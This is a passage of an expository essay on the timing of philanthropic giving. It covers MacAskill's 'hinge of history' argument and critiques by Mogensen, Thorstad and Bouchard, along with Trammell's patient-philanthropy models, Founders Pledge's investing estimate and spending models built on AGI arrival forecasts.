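MacAskill accepted most of Shulman's points, but he treated them as evidence for updating a prior and said that his estimate of 0.1% to 1% already included them. Wiblin found the critics more persuasive and guessed that people would settle on about 10%. In a later session, *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, MacAskill regretted that the discussion had focused on the prior. He thought that particular facts about the present, above all its growth rate, deserved more attention.

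The early prior is of limited use to a donor deciding when to spend, because it makes the present far more likely to be the hinge than a century a million years away, but hardly more likely than the next century. With Wiblin's chance of one in 1,000 per century, waiting fifty years carries only a 0.05% risk of missing the event.

### Mogensen on the prior

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, published in *Analysis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) attacks both of MacAskill's main arguments. He begins with the wording of the claim. MacAskill asks whether people alive now are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. Anyone who knew this was true would also know that humanity would survive for a very long time, and so would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, calling the present a hinge because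 survival is in doubt.

Mogensen's repair is to say that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while also fearing extinction within decades. It may seem that the prior should then be one divided by the expected number. But the self-sampling assumption gives a chance of 1/*n* for each possible population *n*, and the overall chance is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each population is. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, then

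P(a given person is among the million most influential) = E(1/*N*), not 1/E(*N*)

E(1/*N*) can be much larger than 1/E(*N*). Suppose the number of people is equally likely to be ten billion or a billion billion, so that *N* is either 10,000 or a trillion. Then 1/E(*N*) is about one in 500 billion, while E(1/*N*) is about one in 20,000, nearly all of which comes from the smaller population. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last, which makes the prior at least one in 77,000. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the one in a million trillion that MacAskill had offered.

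One in 77,000 is still small, but mostly for a reason that need not concern a donor deciding when to give. If the people now alive are the last, the million most influential present and future people are all among them. Any particular person is unlikely to be one of that million only because billions of others are also alive. The chance that the whole million are alive now is at least 10%. MacAskill obscured this by switching from comparing centuries to comparing people.

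He answered, as he had to Kiely, that longtermists can set short futures aside. He told Wiblin and Harris that being the most influential person in a short future was much more likely but "not that interesting". He also admitted that he was not comfortable with how his priors handled extinction. Kiely's reply applies here too, because a future may be short only because people failed to secure a long one.

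MacAskill might base his argument only on people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so a random person's chance of being among the million most influential people is at most one in 100,000, whatever happens next. Mogensen rejects this as irrelevant to the decision about when to spend, since nobody can send money to the past. Besides, MacAskill himself believes that people are more influential today than at any earlier time.

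### Has influence really been rising?

MacAskill's other argument was that influence has risen over the centuries and should keep rising. Mogensen points out that MacAskill mostly shows that the present compares well with earlier dates, not that each earlier period compared well with the one before it. The present would then be an exception, and by MacAskill's own sampling rule that claim starts with a low probability. This criticism is a little harsh, because MacAskill's remarks about 1920 and 1970 imply that people had learned a great deal since 1600, which is at least the beginning of a trend.

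Mogensen also finds it odd to say that later people could have more influence than earlier ones, since whatever people do today depends on what their ancestors left them. The claim makes sense only because MacAskill defines influence in a technical way, and Mogensen thinks the definition is unclear in several places.

One problem for MacAskill's definition of influence is how to account for ignorance and bad values. He attributes the small influence of people in 1600 partly to their ignorance, but his definition uses the probabilities of the person judging today. Judged by today's knowledge, some action open to a merchant in 1600 may have had enormous expected value, even though he couldn't have identified it. Similarly, the merchant's approval of slavery made him less likely to choose well, but it did not reduce the good that he *could* have done. Mogensen suggests a solution, which he credits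 to a referee and another philosopher. We would suppose that the merchant had tried to do as much good as possible, use his moral and factual beliefs to work out what he would have chosen, and use our own to judge how good that choice would have been. This approach fits MacAskill's examples well.

The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investing, but seems to count shaping a society's lasting values as spending. A campaign to make more people care impartially about others would then be investing, but a campaign to persuade a country to abolish judicial torture would be spending. One could instead define investing as using resources for distant benefits. But longtermists think nearly all of an action's value lies in distant benefits, so for them that definition would trivially settle the debate in favor of investing.

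Mogensen's last objection bears directly on the timing of gifts. A donor has to choose between spending and investing, so the relevant comparison is between the two at the same date. MacAskill instead compares spending at one date with spending at another. Suppose that spending a dollar and investing one have always done equal good, and that both do ten times as much good today as in 1600. A donor today should still be indifferent between them.

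That case is possible, but only if funds lose much of their value before they are spent. Investing a dollar means that someone else spends it later, with interest. If spending does more good with every generation, and the money arrives intact, then investing must do more good than spending now. The two can be equal only if funds lose enough, through fraud, war or changes of purpose, to cancel both the interest and the improvement in opportunities. Over four centuries, most funds may well have lost that much. Mogensen's objection therefore depends on the loss rate, which MacAskill did not try to estimate for the past.

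### Acting on a small chance

MacAskill had accepted Greg Lewis's argument about which dates are worth comparing. According to Wiblin and Harris, Lewis also argued that donors who start out as sceptical as MacAskill might never become more than about 1% confident that they were living at the hinge, even if they were. Each generation would look at its evidence, decide that the hinge was probably still to come, and pass the money on, until humanity died out with the fund unspent. Lewis therefore thought people should be willing to act on evidence about as strong as today's.

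MacAskill agreed that nobody needs to be confident before acting, but he thought the decision depends on how the present chance compares with the chance donors could face in 20 or 50 years. He disagreed with Lewis's claim that a 1% chance could justify spending everything now, because a donor who sees a 1% chance today will probably see another within the next century. He expected donors to spend some money every year and invest the rest, in proportions that would depend on diminishing returns, the rate of return, the number of future longtermists and how fast people learn.

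Nuclear weapons were new and plainly dangerous in the early Cold War, and some commenters thought that an altruist of the 1950s should have spent money at once on reducing the danger. MacAskill replied that by Ord's estimates, an existential catastrophe is about a hundred times more likely to come from AI than from nuclear war, so it would have been better to save the money for AI. A donor who waited only until the 1980s might have wasted it on the dangers of nanotechnology. He made an exception for the struggle against fascism and Stalinism, which he thought mattered more than the invention of nuclear weapons. Even an ideology that could not last forever on its own could have a permanent effect if it were still in power when some later event fixed the world's values.

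Ord's figures, however, are for the hundred years after 2020, so they do not show how dangerous the 1950s and 1960s were. A war that ended civilisation in those decades would have made a fund saved for work on AI risk worthless.

In *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, MacAskill pointed out that even if this is the most influential century, a donor still has to decide whether to give this year. He wished he had stressed this more in his post, because he found it much easier to doubt that any particular year is special. A small donor's best plan might be to wait through most of a lifetime and then "pounce and invest everything" when an exceptional opportunity comes. Ord's prior and Mogensen's correction do not help with this choice, since both concern whole generations.

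### The evidence from growth and AI

Evidence about dates would help more, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered some in his comment on MacAskill's post. Economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice, after the invention of farming and again with the industrial revolution. If you measure the interval between the two in doublings of the economy instead of years, a third acceleration could well come within the next 80 to 100 years. People would then develop new technologies much faster, including any that could destroy them or fix their values permanently. Christiano thought the chance of such an acceleration this century was certainly above 10%.

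MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that he would put it at about 10%, so the two estimates were close. He doubted the method, though. If a change of climate started farming and a change of culture started the industrial revolution, then neither depended on the economy doubling a set number of times. Another researcher had also told him that the population figures for prehistory were little better than guesses. He was even more sceptical of fitting a single, ever-steeper curve to all of history, because such a curve would have reached infinite growth by about 1960. Living through an acceleration also does not guarantee influence, since early farmers had no idea what was at stake. A few months later he was somewhat more sympathetic to the idea that growth might reach 5% or 10% a year in the coming century.

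Ord's evidence was about AI itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview he put the chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within a century at about 50%, in line with what typical AI experts said. If they did, he thought there was a one-in-five chance that humanity would lose control of its future, which makes the overall risk 10%. He said that someone who put the risk at 2% would not be unreasonable, and that the lower figure would hardly change what people ought to do. He objected to starting with a probability near zero and demanding proof, as MacAskill's approach can seem to require. He thought this may help keep errors out of science, but that a person trying to form an accurate belief should be realistic rather than sceptical.

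Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, made a fuller case in his blog series *The Most Important Century* (2021). He began with the suspicion, which MacAskill shares, that the hinge claim is too extraordinary to believe, and replied that every view of humanity's future is extraordinary. On what he called the radical view, people or their creations begin spreading through the galaxy this century. On the conservative view, they take far longer, but even if they need 100,000 years, people alive today come at the very start of a civilisation that could last for billions. On the sceptical view, they never spread, and the last few centuries of rapid growth are a brief burst in a long and otherwise slow history.

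This argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects the hinge claim merely because it sounds absurd, but it does not single out the present century. If expansion takes 100,000 years, the decisive events could happen in any of a thousand centuries, most of which come after ours.

Karnofsky narrowed the range based on his expectations about AI. He argued that systems able to do the work of scientists and engineers could compress what would otherwise take thousands of years into a few decades. In 2021, he put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His forecasts rested partly on surveys of AI researchers and partly on estimates of how much computing power such a system would need and when someone could afford it. This partly answers MacAskill's complaint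 that the case for a hinge mostly does not extend any measured trend, because the price of computing had a long record. The amount of computing needed was still a guess.

The forecast 10% chance over 15 years is about 0.7% a year, well below the return MacAskill assumed on a fund. So someone could agree with Karnofsky about the century's importance and still think, in 2021, that most of the money should be saved for later.

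### High risk without a safe future

Ord, Karnofsky and Christiano all describe dangers that people may face soon. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that danger alone gives little support to the claim that reducing it is enormously valuable. For that claim to hold, the risk also has to fall afterwards, as MacAskill notes too.

The arithmetic is simple, and Ord had described the same model in his interview. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in every century, and let each century that humanity survives be worth *v*. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/*r* centuries. Removing a fraction *f* of the present century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*. The gain is

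(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The level of risk cancels out, so abolishing this century's risk entirely is worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. That is a lot by ordinary standards, but far less than the astronomical figures longtermists often use. A project that halved the risk in every century would be worth more if the risk were low. It would add two centuries to the expected future if the risk were 50%, and a hundred if it were 1%.

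The result changes if the risk later falls. If the risk is 20% in this century and each of the next two, then drops to 0.01% per century, abolishing this century's risk is worth about 1,280 centuries. The figure is about 13 if the risk drops only to 1%, and about 24 if it drops to 0.01% but only after twenty more dangerous centuries. The value is therefore very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad asked why anyone should expect either, and doubted that growing wisdom or settlements on other planets would be enough.

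Ord gave 80,000 Hours hopeful but thin reasons for expecting the risk to fall. He thinks the moral case for protecting the future is clear and that people have barely heard it. He pointed out that concern for animals and the environment grew very quickly in the 20th century, and that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within about ten years of the start of the environmental movement. Koehler answered that these examples made her more worried, since factory farming and climate change were both getting worse despite strong arguments and wide concern. Ord himself explained that governments neglect such risks because most of the benefit of reducing them goes to people in other countries. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so its citizens receive about 1% of the benefit when it makes the world safer. He also argued that a period this dangerous cannot last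 for many centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. This argument suggests that the period will be short, but gives no reason to think it will end well.

Wiblin argued that the conclusion can hold even without confidence that the risk will fall. Suppose the risk has a one-third chance each of rising, staying level or falling. Nearly all the expected value lies in the case where it falls, because humanity lasts for a very long time only in that case, so an altruist can act as though it were true. This works if it is reasonable to give a one-third, or even one-thirtieth, chance that the risk will fall to almost nothing. As that chance gets smaller, the argument comes to depend on the unsolved problem of how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

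Thorstad's objection also affects the case for saving. If existential risk is 20% in every century, it adds only about 0.2% a year to the chance that a fund never gets spent, and money does as much good in any century that humanity reaches. A donor with a safe fund and a positive return should therefore wait. Present danger favours spending soon only if later centuries will be much safer, because money saved for them would then do much less good.

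The replies by Ord, Shulman and Mogensen weaken the prior the most, enough that a few pieces of decent evidence could make the hinge claim credible. Christiano and Karnofsky supply such evidence, though much of it is forecasts. Lewis, Thorstad and the second half of Mogensen's paper address the link between the hinge claim and spending. MacAskill's position holds up better there, because a critic can be right that this century is decisive without having shown that a dollar should be spent this year.

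## The economic case for patient philanthropy

MacAskill argued for investing because a fund can grow enormously and the present is probably not the hinge of history. Philip Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute, argued that patient donors can expect to gain from saving at most times, whether or not those times are special, because other people are impatient and interest rates reflect their impatience. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Trammell explained the reasoning less formally in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

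### Other people's impatience

A donor does more good by waiting only if the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good. That cost rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar helps them less. In Trammell's example it rises by 4% a year. If people cared as much about next year as about this one, they would accept a 4% return on their savings. Most people would rather have the benefit now, so they want a higher return for waiting. If they want an extra 2%, the interest rate is 6%. A donor who doesn't mind when the benefit comes earns 6% while the cost of doing good rises by 4%, so each year of waiting lets the donor do about 2% more good, and these gains compound.

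Economists express this with the Ramsey formula:

interest rate = impatience + (η × growth in consumption per person)

Here η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. When a person's consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar helps them η% less. The second term is the rate at which the cost of helping rises, and subtracting it leaves impatience as the donor's gain. Trammell thinks people's discounting of their descendants' welfare may matter even more than their discounting of their own.

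Trammell considers an extreme case in which poverty disappears and the only people left to help are investors in rich countries, whose incomes grow by 2% a year while the fund grows by 4.4%. After 279 years, they are about 250 times richer and the fund is about 165,000 times larger. By his calculation, giving them the money would then do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. Trammell does not recommend this, but uses it to show that the end of poverty would not by itself defeat the case for waiting. His argument depends on the untestable assumption that money still does some good for people hundreds of times richer than today's investors.

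A more practical worry is that poor countries sometimes grow faster than a fund does, because people there cannot borrow to pay for projects with high returns. Trammell accepts that this can make it better to give now than in a few years, but he replies that poor countries cannot outgrow the rest of the world forever, and that the fund starts to gain again once they have caught up. Catching up could take a long time. GiveWell sometimes uses an η of 1.59, according to a comment on the forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*. At that value, people whose incomes grow by 4% a year become about 6.4% more expensive to help each year, which is more than many funds earn.

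It is also unclear how much of a fund's return comes from impatience. Trammell cites the stock market's real return of over 7% a year during the past century, but acknowledges that part of any such return is payment for risk. To illustrate impatience, he notes that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so someone who buys land and sells such a lease gets everything from year 100 onwards for a tenth of the price. This amounts to a gain of only about 2.3% a year on top of any rise in land prices. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, a study of such leases, treats similar prices as evidence that people discount the distant future at a low rate, below 2.6% a year.

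### How much a lone funder should spend

Even if waiting brings a positive gain, a large funder shouldn't necessarily save everything, because spending has diminishing returns. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024), a working paper first issued in 2021, begins with a funder who spends alone on one purpose, earns a constant return r, and discounts future good at a rate of δ (delta) a year. A patient funder's δ contains no impatience, but it isn't zero. The forum post *Should patient philanthropists invest differently* lists its components as confiscation, value drift, and the chance that extinction or economic collapse makes the money useless.

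The best spending rate follows from a short argument. Suppose the funder moves a dollar of spending from this year to next year. The dollar grows by r, but the good it does counts for δ less. On the best schedule no such move can help, so the value of the last dollar spent must fall by r − δ each year. It falls by η% whenever spending rises by 1%, so spending must grow by (r − δ) ÷ η a year. A funder who always spends the same share s of the fund leaves the fund, and therefore the spending, growing at r − s. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

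s = r − (r − δ) ÷ η

With a return of 5% and a discount rate of 0.5%, the spending rate is 0.5% a year if η is 1, and 2.75% if η is 2. A fund of $1 billion would therefore give $5 million or $27.5 million in the first year. Annual giving then grows by 4.5% a year if η is 1 and by 2.25% if η is 2, so the programme that starts smaller overtakes the other after about 76 years. The forum post *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* credits the original result to the economist Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928, and this version to Trammell.

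When η is 1, the funder spends at the rate δ, whatever the investment return. A higher return makes waiting more rewarding but also makes the funder richer, and the two effects cancel. When the returns to spending diminish more slowly (η below 1), there may be no best schedule. With η at 0.5 and an investment return of 5%, one exists only if δ is above 2.5%. Below that, spending more slowly is always better, but never spending achieves nothing.

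Nobody has measured η for work on AI risk. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done, which corresponds to an η of 1. However, he applied this assumption to the total work done before a deadline rather than to each year's spending.

### Where the hinge comes in

The rule so far assumes that a given amount of spending does as much good in one year as in any other. If influentialness instead grows by g a year, future good gains g while it loses δ, so the discount rate in the formula becomes δ − g:

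s = r − (r − δ + g) ÷ η

In the talk *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, Trammell (2020) described the hinge as a time of high-impact opportunities that will soon vanish, which corresponds to a negative g in the formula. If influentialness falls by 2% a year, the effective discount rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the spending rate rises to 2.5% with η at 1, or 3.75% with η at 2. If influentialness rises by 1% a year, as MacAskill's argument from past trends might suggest, the spending rate drops to 2.25% with η at 2, while with η at 1 it is always better to keep waiting.

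The formula depends on how fast the importance of the present is changing, not on how important the present is. It assumes a constant rate of change, which poorly describes a hinge that lasts for a while and then ends. Suppose that money does ten times as much good during the next 20 years as at any later time, and keep r at 5%, δ at 0.5% and η at 1. The funder should then spend about 2.7% of the fund in the first year instead of 0.5%, and after 20 years the fund would still be about a third larger than at the start. Even a tenfold hinge does not justify emptying the fund, because spending within the 20 years has diminishing returns and a very long future follows. Only a much steeper fall in influentialness, such as value lock-in or the arrival of AGI might bring, would justify that.

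Trammell has pointed out that if everyone sees an extra 1% yearly risk of extinction, investors should demand a return about one percentage point higher, so a small donor who preferred investing before should still prefer it. He concedes that markets may not work like this. Even if they do, a lone funder should spend faster, because the return r and the discount rate δ both rise by one percentage point in the formula, which raises the spending rate by the same amount.

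### When others fund the same cause

Most causes have several funders, and the value of another dollar depends on how much they all spend. Trammell found that this pushes patient funders towards spending nothing for a long time.

Suppose two foundations with $1 billion each support the same work, with returns of 5% and η at 1. The impatient one has a discount rate of 2% and the patient one 0.5%. If the patient foundation controlled all $2 billion, it would spend 0.5%, or $10 million, in the first year. But the impatient foundation is already spending 2% of its own money, or $20 million, which is twice what the patient foundation thinks the cause should get. The impatient foundation's spending will rise by 3% a year, which makes each further dollar about 3% less useful each year. A saved dollar grows by 5%, which is more than that 3% and the patient foundation's 0.5% discount combined, so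 the patient foundation does better to save everything. Its fund then grows by 5% a year while the impatient one grows by 3%. It should start to give only after about 55 years, when its fund is three times as large as the other and the impatient foundation's spending has fallen to 0.5% of their combined funds.

This assumes that the impatient foundation ignores the patient one. If the impatient foundation looks ahead, it can leave the later years to the patient one and spend its own money sooner. By Trammell's formulas, its spending would start at about 3.1% of its fund, and its money would run out after about 53 years. The patient foundation would then take over, and total spending would fall by about half on that day. Both foundations would prefer smoother spending, but the impatient one gains an advantage by moving first.

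The wait gets longer as the patient funder's share shrinks. If the funder has 1% of the money instead of half, and the other figures are unchanged, the wait is roughly 260 to 285 years. Trammell roughly estimated that a perfectly patient donor to a narrow cause should start spending after about fifty years if the only other funder is equally large and about as impatient as people usually are. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general in effect shares the cause with everyone on Earth, and would have to wait, perhaps for a thousand years, until the fund made up a large part of the world's wealth. Trammell added that such a fund would probably never get that far, even though waiting still has the highest expected benefit.

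Trammell applied the same reasoning to COVID-19. Most of the damage would come within a few years, so governments and impatient donors were willing to pay for whatever could help. Wiblin and colleagues report his view that patient donors should wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they are rich enough to prepare for similar ones.

Funders differ in patience. In a survey Trammell cites, 44% of 377 effective altruists reported no pure time preference, while 10% reported a rate of at least 5% a year. But complete separation is only one possible outcome of the game. He proves that any arrangement both funders prefer to separation can also be stable, if each threatens to return to separation when the other cheats. For example, the patient foundation might pay for some early work on condition that the impatient one saves more. In his 2020 paper, he also considered subsidies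 and found that the patient donor often does best to invest everything until it is rich enough to pay impatient funders to follow the patient schedule.

The results also depend on the cause still mattering after impatient donors have spent their money. This is plausible for human welfare in general, but much less so for a danger that people will either survive or not within a few decades.

### Founders Pledge's estimate

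Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, tried to put numbers on the choice. According to *Long term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, a forum post from January 2020, Trammell's early work and MacAskill's post on the hinge prompted the project. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) imagines a member called Mary who has $1 million and wants to do as much long-term good as possible. She can give it away today or put it in an index fund for ten years and then give it to the best opportunity that Founders Pledge can find. The model multiplies three factors:

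later impact ÷ present impact = financial growth × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money still goes to high-impact work after ten years. Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that Mary does more good by investing than by giving now. The estimated ratio of good done by investing to good done by giving now averages nine, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40.

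Growth explains most of the 70%, since an index fund typically doubles in a decade before inflation. It can't explain the average of nine, which comes mainly from what Founders Pledge calls exogenous learning, the discoveries that others will make whether or not Mary gives. Many of the experts it surveyed saw a meaningful chance that ten more years of research would uncover opportunities more than ten times as good. They thought this would probably outweigh the loss of some of the best opportunities to new donors. Persistence mattered least, because Founders Pledge expected a well-designed fund to prevent most of the losses.

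For donors who want to help people alive today, the average ratio was 2.1, with a 50% chance that investing does better. For donors who want to reduce animal suffering, it was 4.2, with a 60% chance. Founders Pledge attributed the lower ratio for helping people alive today to how much researchers already know about global health and poverty.

An average of ratios can mislead. If the ratio of the value of waiting to the value of giving now is equally likely to be 4 or ¼, it averages about 2.1, and so does its inverse, so each option looks about twice as good as the other. The average is a sound guide only if the value of giving today is fixed and all the uncertainty is about the later date. Founders Pledge sets present impact at 1, but donors are also very unsure how much good a gift to protect the long-run future does now. The 70% figure does not have this problem, but it is much weaker support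 for investing than the ninefold average.

Founders Pledge also counted flexibility in favour of investing. A donor who saves can still change her mind about when to give, and can wait for an exceptional opportunity, as MacAskill suggested. Founders Pledge did not confidently claim that investing is better, but it recommended that members consider it. It also treated the result as a strong argument for opening a long-term fund, which became the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

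### Whether a fund can last

Founders Pledge cites the success of Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years. By 1990, Boston had received about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2.3 million. But by one critic's estimate, the estate of the American businessman Wellington Burt shrank from roughly $400 million to $100 million in today's money over almost a century, although the US economy boomed and nobody confiscated it. Many temples, monasteries and Islamic charitable endowments, called waqfs, that were supposed to last forever have not survived.

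Trammell replied that so many failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because one conquest can destroy thousands of endowments at once. If such a disaster has a 0.5% chance each year, an endowment has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If someone split a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs and they all disappeared, that would not show that a waqf's chance of surviving is below one in a billion. His critic answered that the real endowments had separate managers, assets and purposes, and that many failed without any conquest. Trammell is right that correlated failures are weaker evidence, but the many ways endowments fail suggest a yearly risk well above that of conquest alone.

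The record is less discouraging over shorter periods. A fund with a 0.5% yearly loss rate has a 78% chance of lasting fifty years, and one with a 2% loss rate has a 36% chance. At a 5% return, the money would grow more than elevenfold in that time, enough to make up for either risk.

The risk of expropriation may grow with the fund, however, and the thousand-year strategy works only if the fund becomes enormous. Governments already limit how long some charities can hold on to money. American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation that earns 7% can't outgrow an economy growing at 2%. Trammell calculates that, as a patient funder's share of a cause shrinks towards zero, a minimum payout can become almost as costly to that funder as losing the entire fund. He also cites a writer in 1961 who feared that trusts with very long plans would "amount to all the total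 value of the world". Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, guessed that if funds tried to accumulate such enormous sums, the chance of governments outlawing the practice would be close to 100%. In an earlier comment on the same post, Trammell had written that his argument allows for a significant risk of expropriation every year. But if the danger rises with the fund's size, the donor should start spending before the fund is big enough to alarm anyone, which rules out most of the thousand-year plan.

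### What the recipients would want

Bouchard's main objection is that waiting does not help the people the money is for. Suppose a donor has $10 billion and shares return 7% a year. The donor can invest the money and give poor people $8.68 trillion in a hundred years, or give them the $10 billion now and let them buy the same shares. They end up with the same amount either way, but if they get the money now, they control it throughout. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, those things are presumably worth more to them. Hanson had instead used recipients' own saving to argue for waiting.

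Trammell replies that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than those people are themselves. A commenter on the post made the related point that most people who will need help in a century do not exist yet, and if a donor gives to their great-grandparents instead, the family will have spent much of the money before they are born. This is a good answer on behalf of future people, but it is weaker for someone alive today, because the donor would be overruling that person's judgement about when help is most useful.

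Bouchard also compared the number of lives saved. At $5,500 each, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life may cost $7.5 million, and the fund's $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.16 million people in 2126. Trammell answered that his argument implies only that some later time is probably better than now, not that this time is a hundred years away. On Bouchard's figures, if costs rose by 2% a year after 2126, the fund could save more people than spending now after about another ten years, assuming no risk of loss for the whole 110 years. With a 0.5% annual risk of loss, it would take about 22 years after 2126.

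Trammell has said that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if ethics turns out to include pure time preference, which would entitle donors to be impatient. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends a view of this kind, on which some duties, including the duty to save people, are stronger toward people who are nearer in time. Lloyd acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this view out of hand.

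A donor who is unsure about δ should still lean towards patience. Suppose δ is equally likely to be 0.5% or, with 3% of pure time preference added, 3.5%. If η is 1 and a dollar's worth of good today counts equally under both rates, the best first-year spending rate is about 0.9%, less than half the 2% average of the two rates. The lower rate has more influence because future good is worth much more under it.

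### Gifts that grow

Some gifts also earn a return. In the comments on Bouchard's post, one writer cited trials of cash transfers in which a durable tin roof returned at least 19% a year, far more than shares do, by sparing the family the cost of replacing a short-lived one. Another commenter replied that such gains do not compound at market rates from one generation to the next, since children inherit only part of their parents' higher income. The high return lasts only as long as the roof, so the family has to reinvest the savings to keep up with a fund over a century. The parents' own benefit also counts, though, and they get nothing from a fund that waits.

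For longtermists, the closest equivalent is spending on recruiting people who will later give to or work for the same cause. Founders Pledge thought that such gifts could match or beat the compound return on shares, even over long periods, because the recruits will benefit from new discoveries just as a fund would. It deliberately left these gifts out of Mary's choice, so its ninefold figure compares saving only with other kinds of giving. If Ord's 2014 guess that an hour of recruiting might yield a hundred hours of later work is anywhere near right, recruiting has a much higher return than any index fund.

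Donors who wait for others' discoveries also benefit only if somebody else pays for them. Trammell pointed out that economists had learned a great deal about which aid works, and that research on farmed animals and the long-term future was only beginning. But much of the knowledge about aid came from running programmes and measuring the results. Bouchard objected that patient donors let others do the early work and then take credit for cheap results, and that effective altruism would not exist if everyone had waited. This objection counts against waiting by anyone who pays for much of a field, but not by one small donor if others will carry on regardless.

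Founders Pledge warned that its advice becomes less valid for budgets above $100 million. Howie Lempel told Trammell in the interview that Open Philanthropy already held a very large share of effective altruists' money. A funder in that position cannot count on impatient donors to pay for the early years of a neglected cause, and it cannot count on learning what works unless it funds the attempts itself. The rule for a lone funder, which in most versions calls for some spending every year, was therefore a better guide for Open Philanthropy than the case with two foundations.

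## Models that add the arrival date of AGI

Most examples of Trammell's rule for a lone funder used a discount rate of only 0.5% a year, which is too low for anyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, within a few decades. Money saved for safety work may lose its purpose once AGI arrives, either because the outcome is bad and nobody is left to spend it or because the outcome is good and the work is finished.

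### A fixed chance every year

The simplest way to include AGI is to assume a 10% chance each year that it arrives and the money stops being useful. The discount rate δ is then 10%. With a return of 5%, the rule s = r − (r − δ) ÷ η gives a spending rate of 10% a year if η is 1 and 7.5% if η is 2, compared with 0.5% and 2.75% before. The fund shrinks every year because the funder gives away more than the fund earns.

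The effect of diminishing returns also reverses when money may soon be useless. A high η is then a reason to hold some money back, because a funder who spends it all quickly wastes much of it. Without that risk, a high η is a reason to start spending sooner, because the fund would otherwise grow too large for anyone to spend well.

A 10% yearly chance of AGI implies even odds that it arrives within about six and a half years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) instead uses 1.6% a year, which implies a 27.5% chance by 2043, within the range an Open Philanthropy panel had given. With that yearly chance, the rule gives a spending rate of 1.6% or 3.3%.

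When η is 1, the rule extends to any forecast: the share to spend in the first year is one divided by the expected number of years until AGI. If the chance of AGI is a constant 10% a year, the expected wait is ten years, so the share is 10%. A year's spending counts only if AGI has not yet arrived, so, ignoring interest, the funder should spend each year in proportion to the chance that it hasn't. That chance is 1 in the first year, and the chances for all years add up to the expected wait.

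A fixed yearly chance of AGI arriving is a crude forecast. In more typical forecasts, the chance is low next year, higher some years later, and then falls. The rule also counts each year's benefits separately, which suits a vaccination programme better than safety research. Research helps only if it is still relevant when AGI arrives, and people may have to finish a certain amount before any of it helps. The answer is the same for vaccination and research if research never goes out of date and every unit adds equally to the chance of success, but neither condition is likely to hold.

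Donors to other causes face the same discount. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* gives the example of a donor who knows that AGI is one year away. If the benefits of slow projects would not outlast AGI's arrival, that donor should fund only projects that help people immediately. A donor who thinks AGI is 50% likely to arrive next year should favour fast projects more than one who thinks it is 10% likely.

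### A threshold of research

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) presents a model in which everyone dies unless safety research reaches a threshold before AGI arrives. A single funder starts with a fixed sum and decides once a decade, over two centuries, how much to spend on research. The rest earns a return. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough. Dickens gives both a log-normal distribution, in which the true figure is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. If the research is complete in time, people survive and spend the leftover money on other good things, and Dickens values that money at the logarithm of the amount.

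Surveys of AI experts at the time suggested a median date of around 2050, and for that date the highest spending rate is about 3% a year. The funder should invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then spend about 30% of the fund per decade once the median date is a few decades away. If that date passes without AGI, spending should fall again, because under a log-normal forecast the expected remaining wait grows after a long period without AGI.

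The best spending schedule depends heavily on when AGI is forecast to arrive. If the median arrival date is 100 years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If it is ten years away, the funder should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year later. Even the 5% rate is only half of what the fixed 10% chance implied with η at 1.

One reason is the value Dickens gives to leftover money. A funder who cares about it will accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to have more to spend after AGI. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan was to spend much more each decade, sometimes the whole fund at once. Dickens changed this because it seemed trivial to conclude that a funder with nothing else to buy should buy a lot of safety research. But a commenter objected that if friendly AGI secures an enormous future, a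 philanthropist's remaining savings matter little compared with the chance of reaching it. This is a strong objection for a longtermist, and Dickens replied only that he had no firm view of what the world would be like after AGI.

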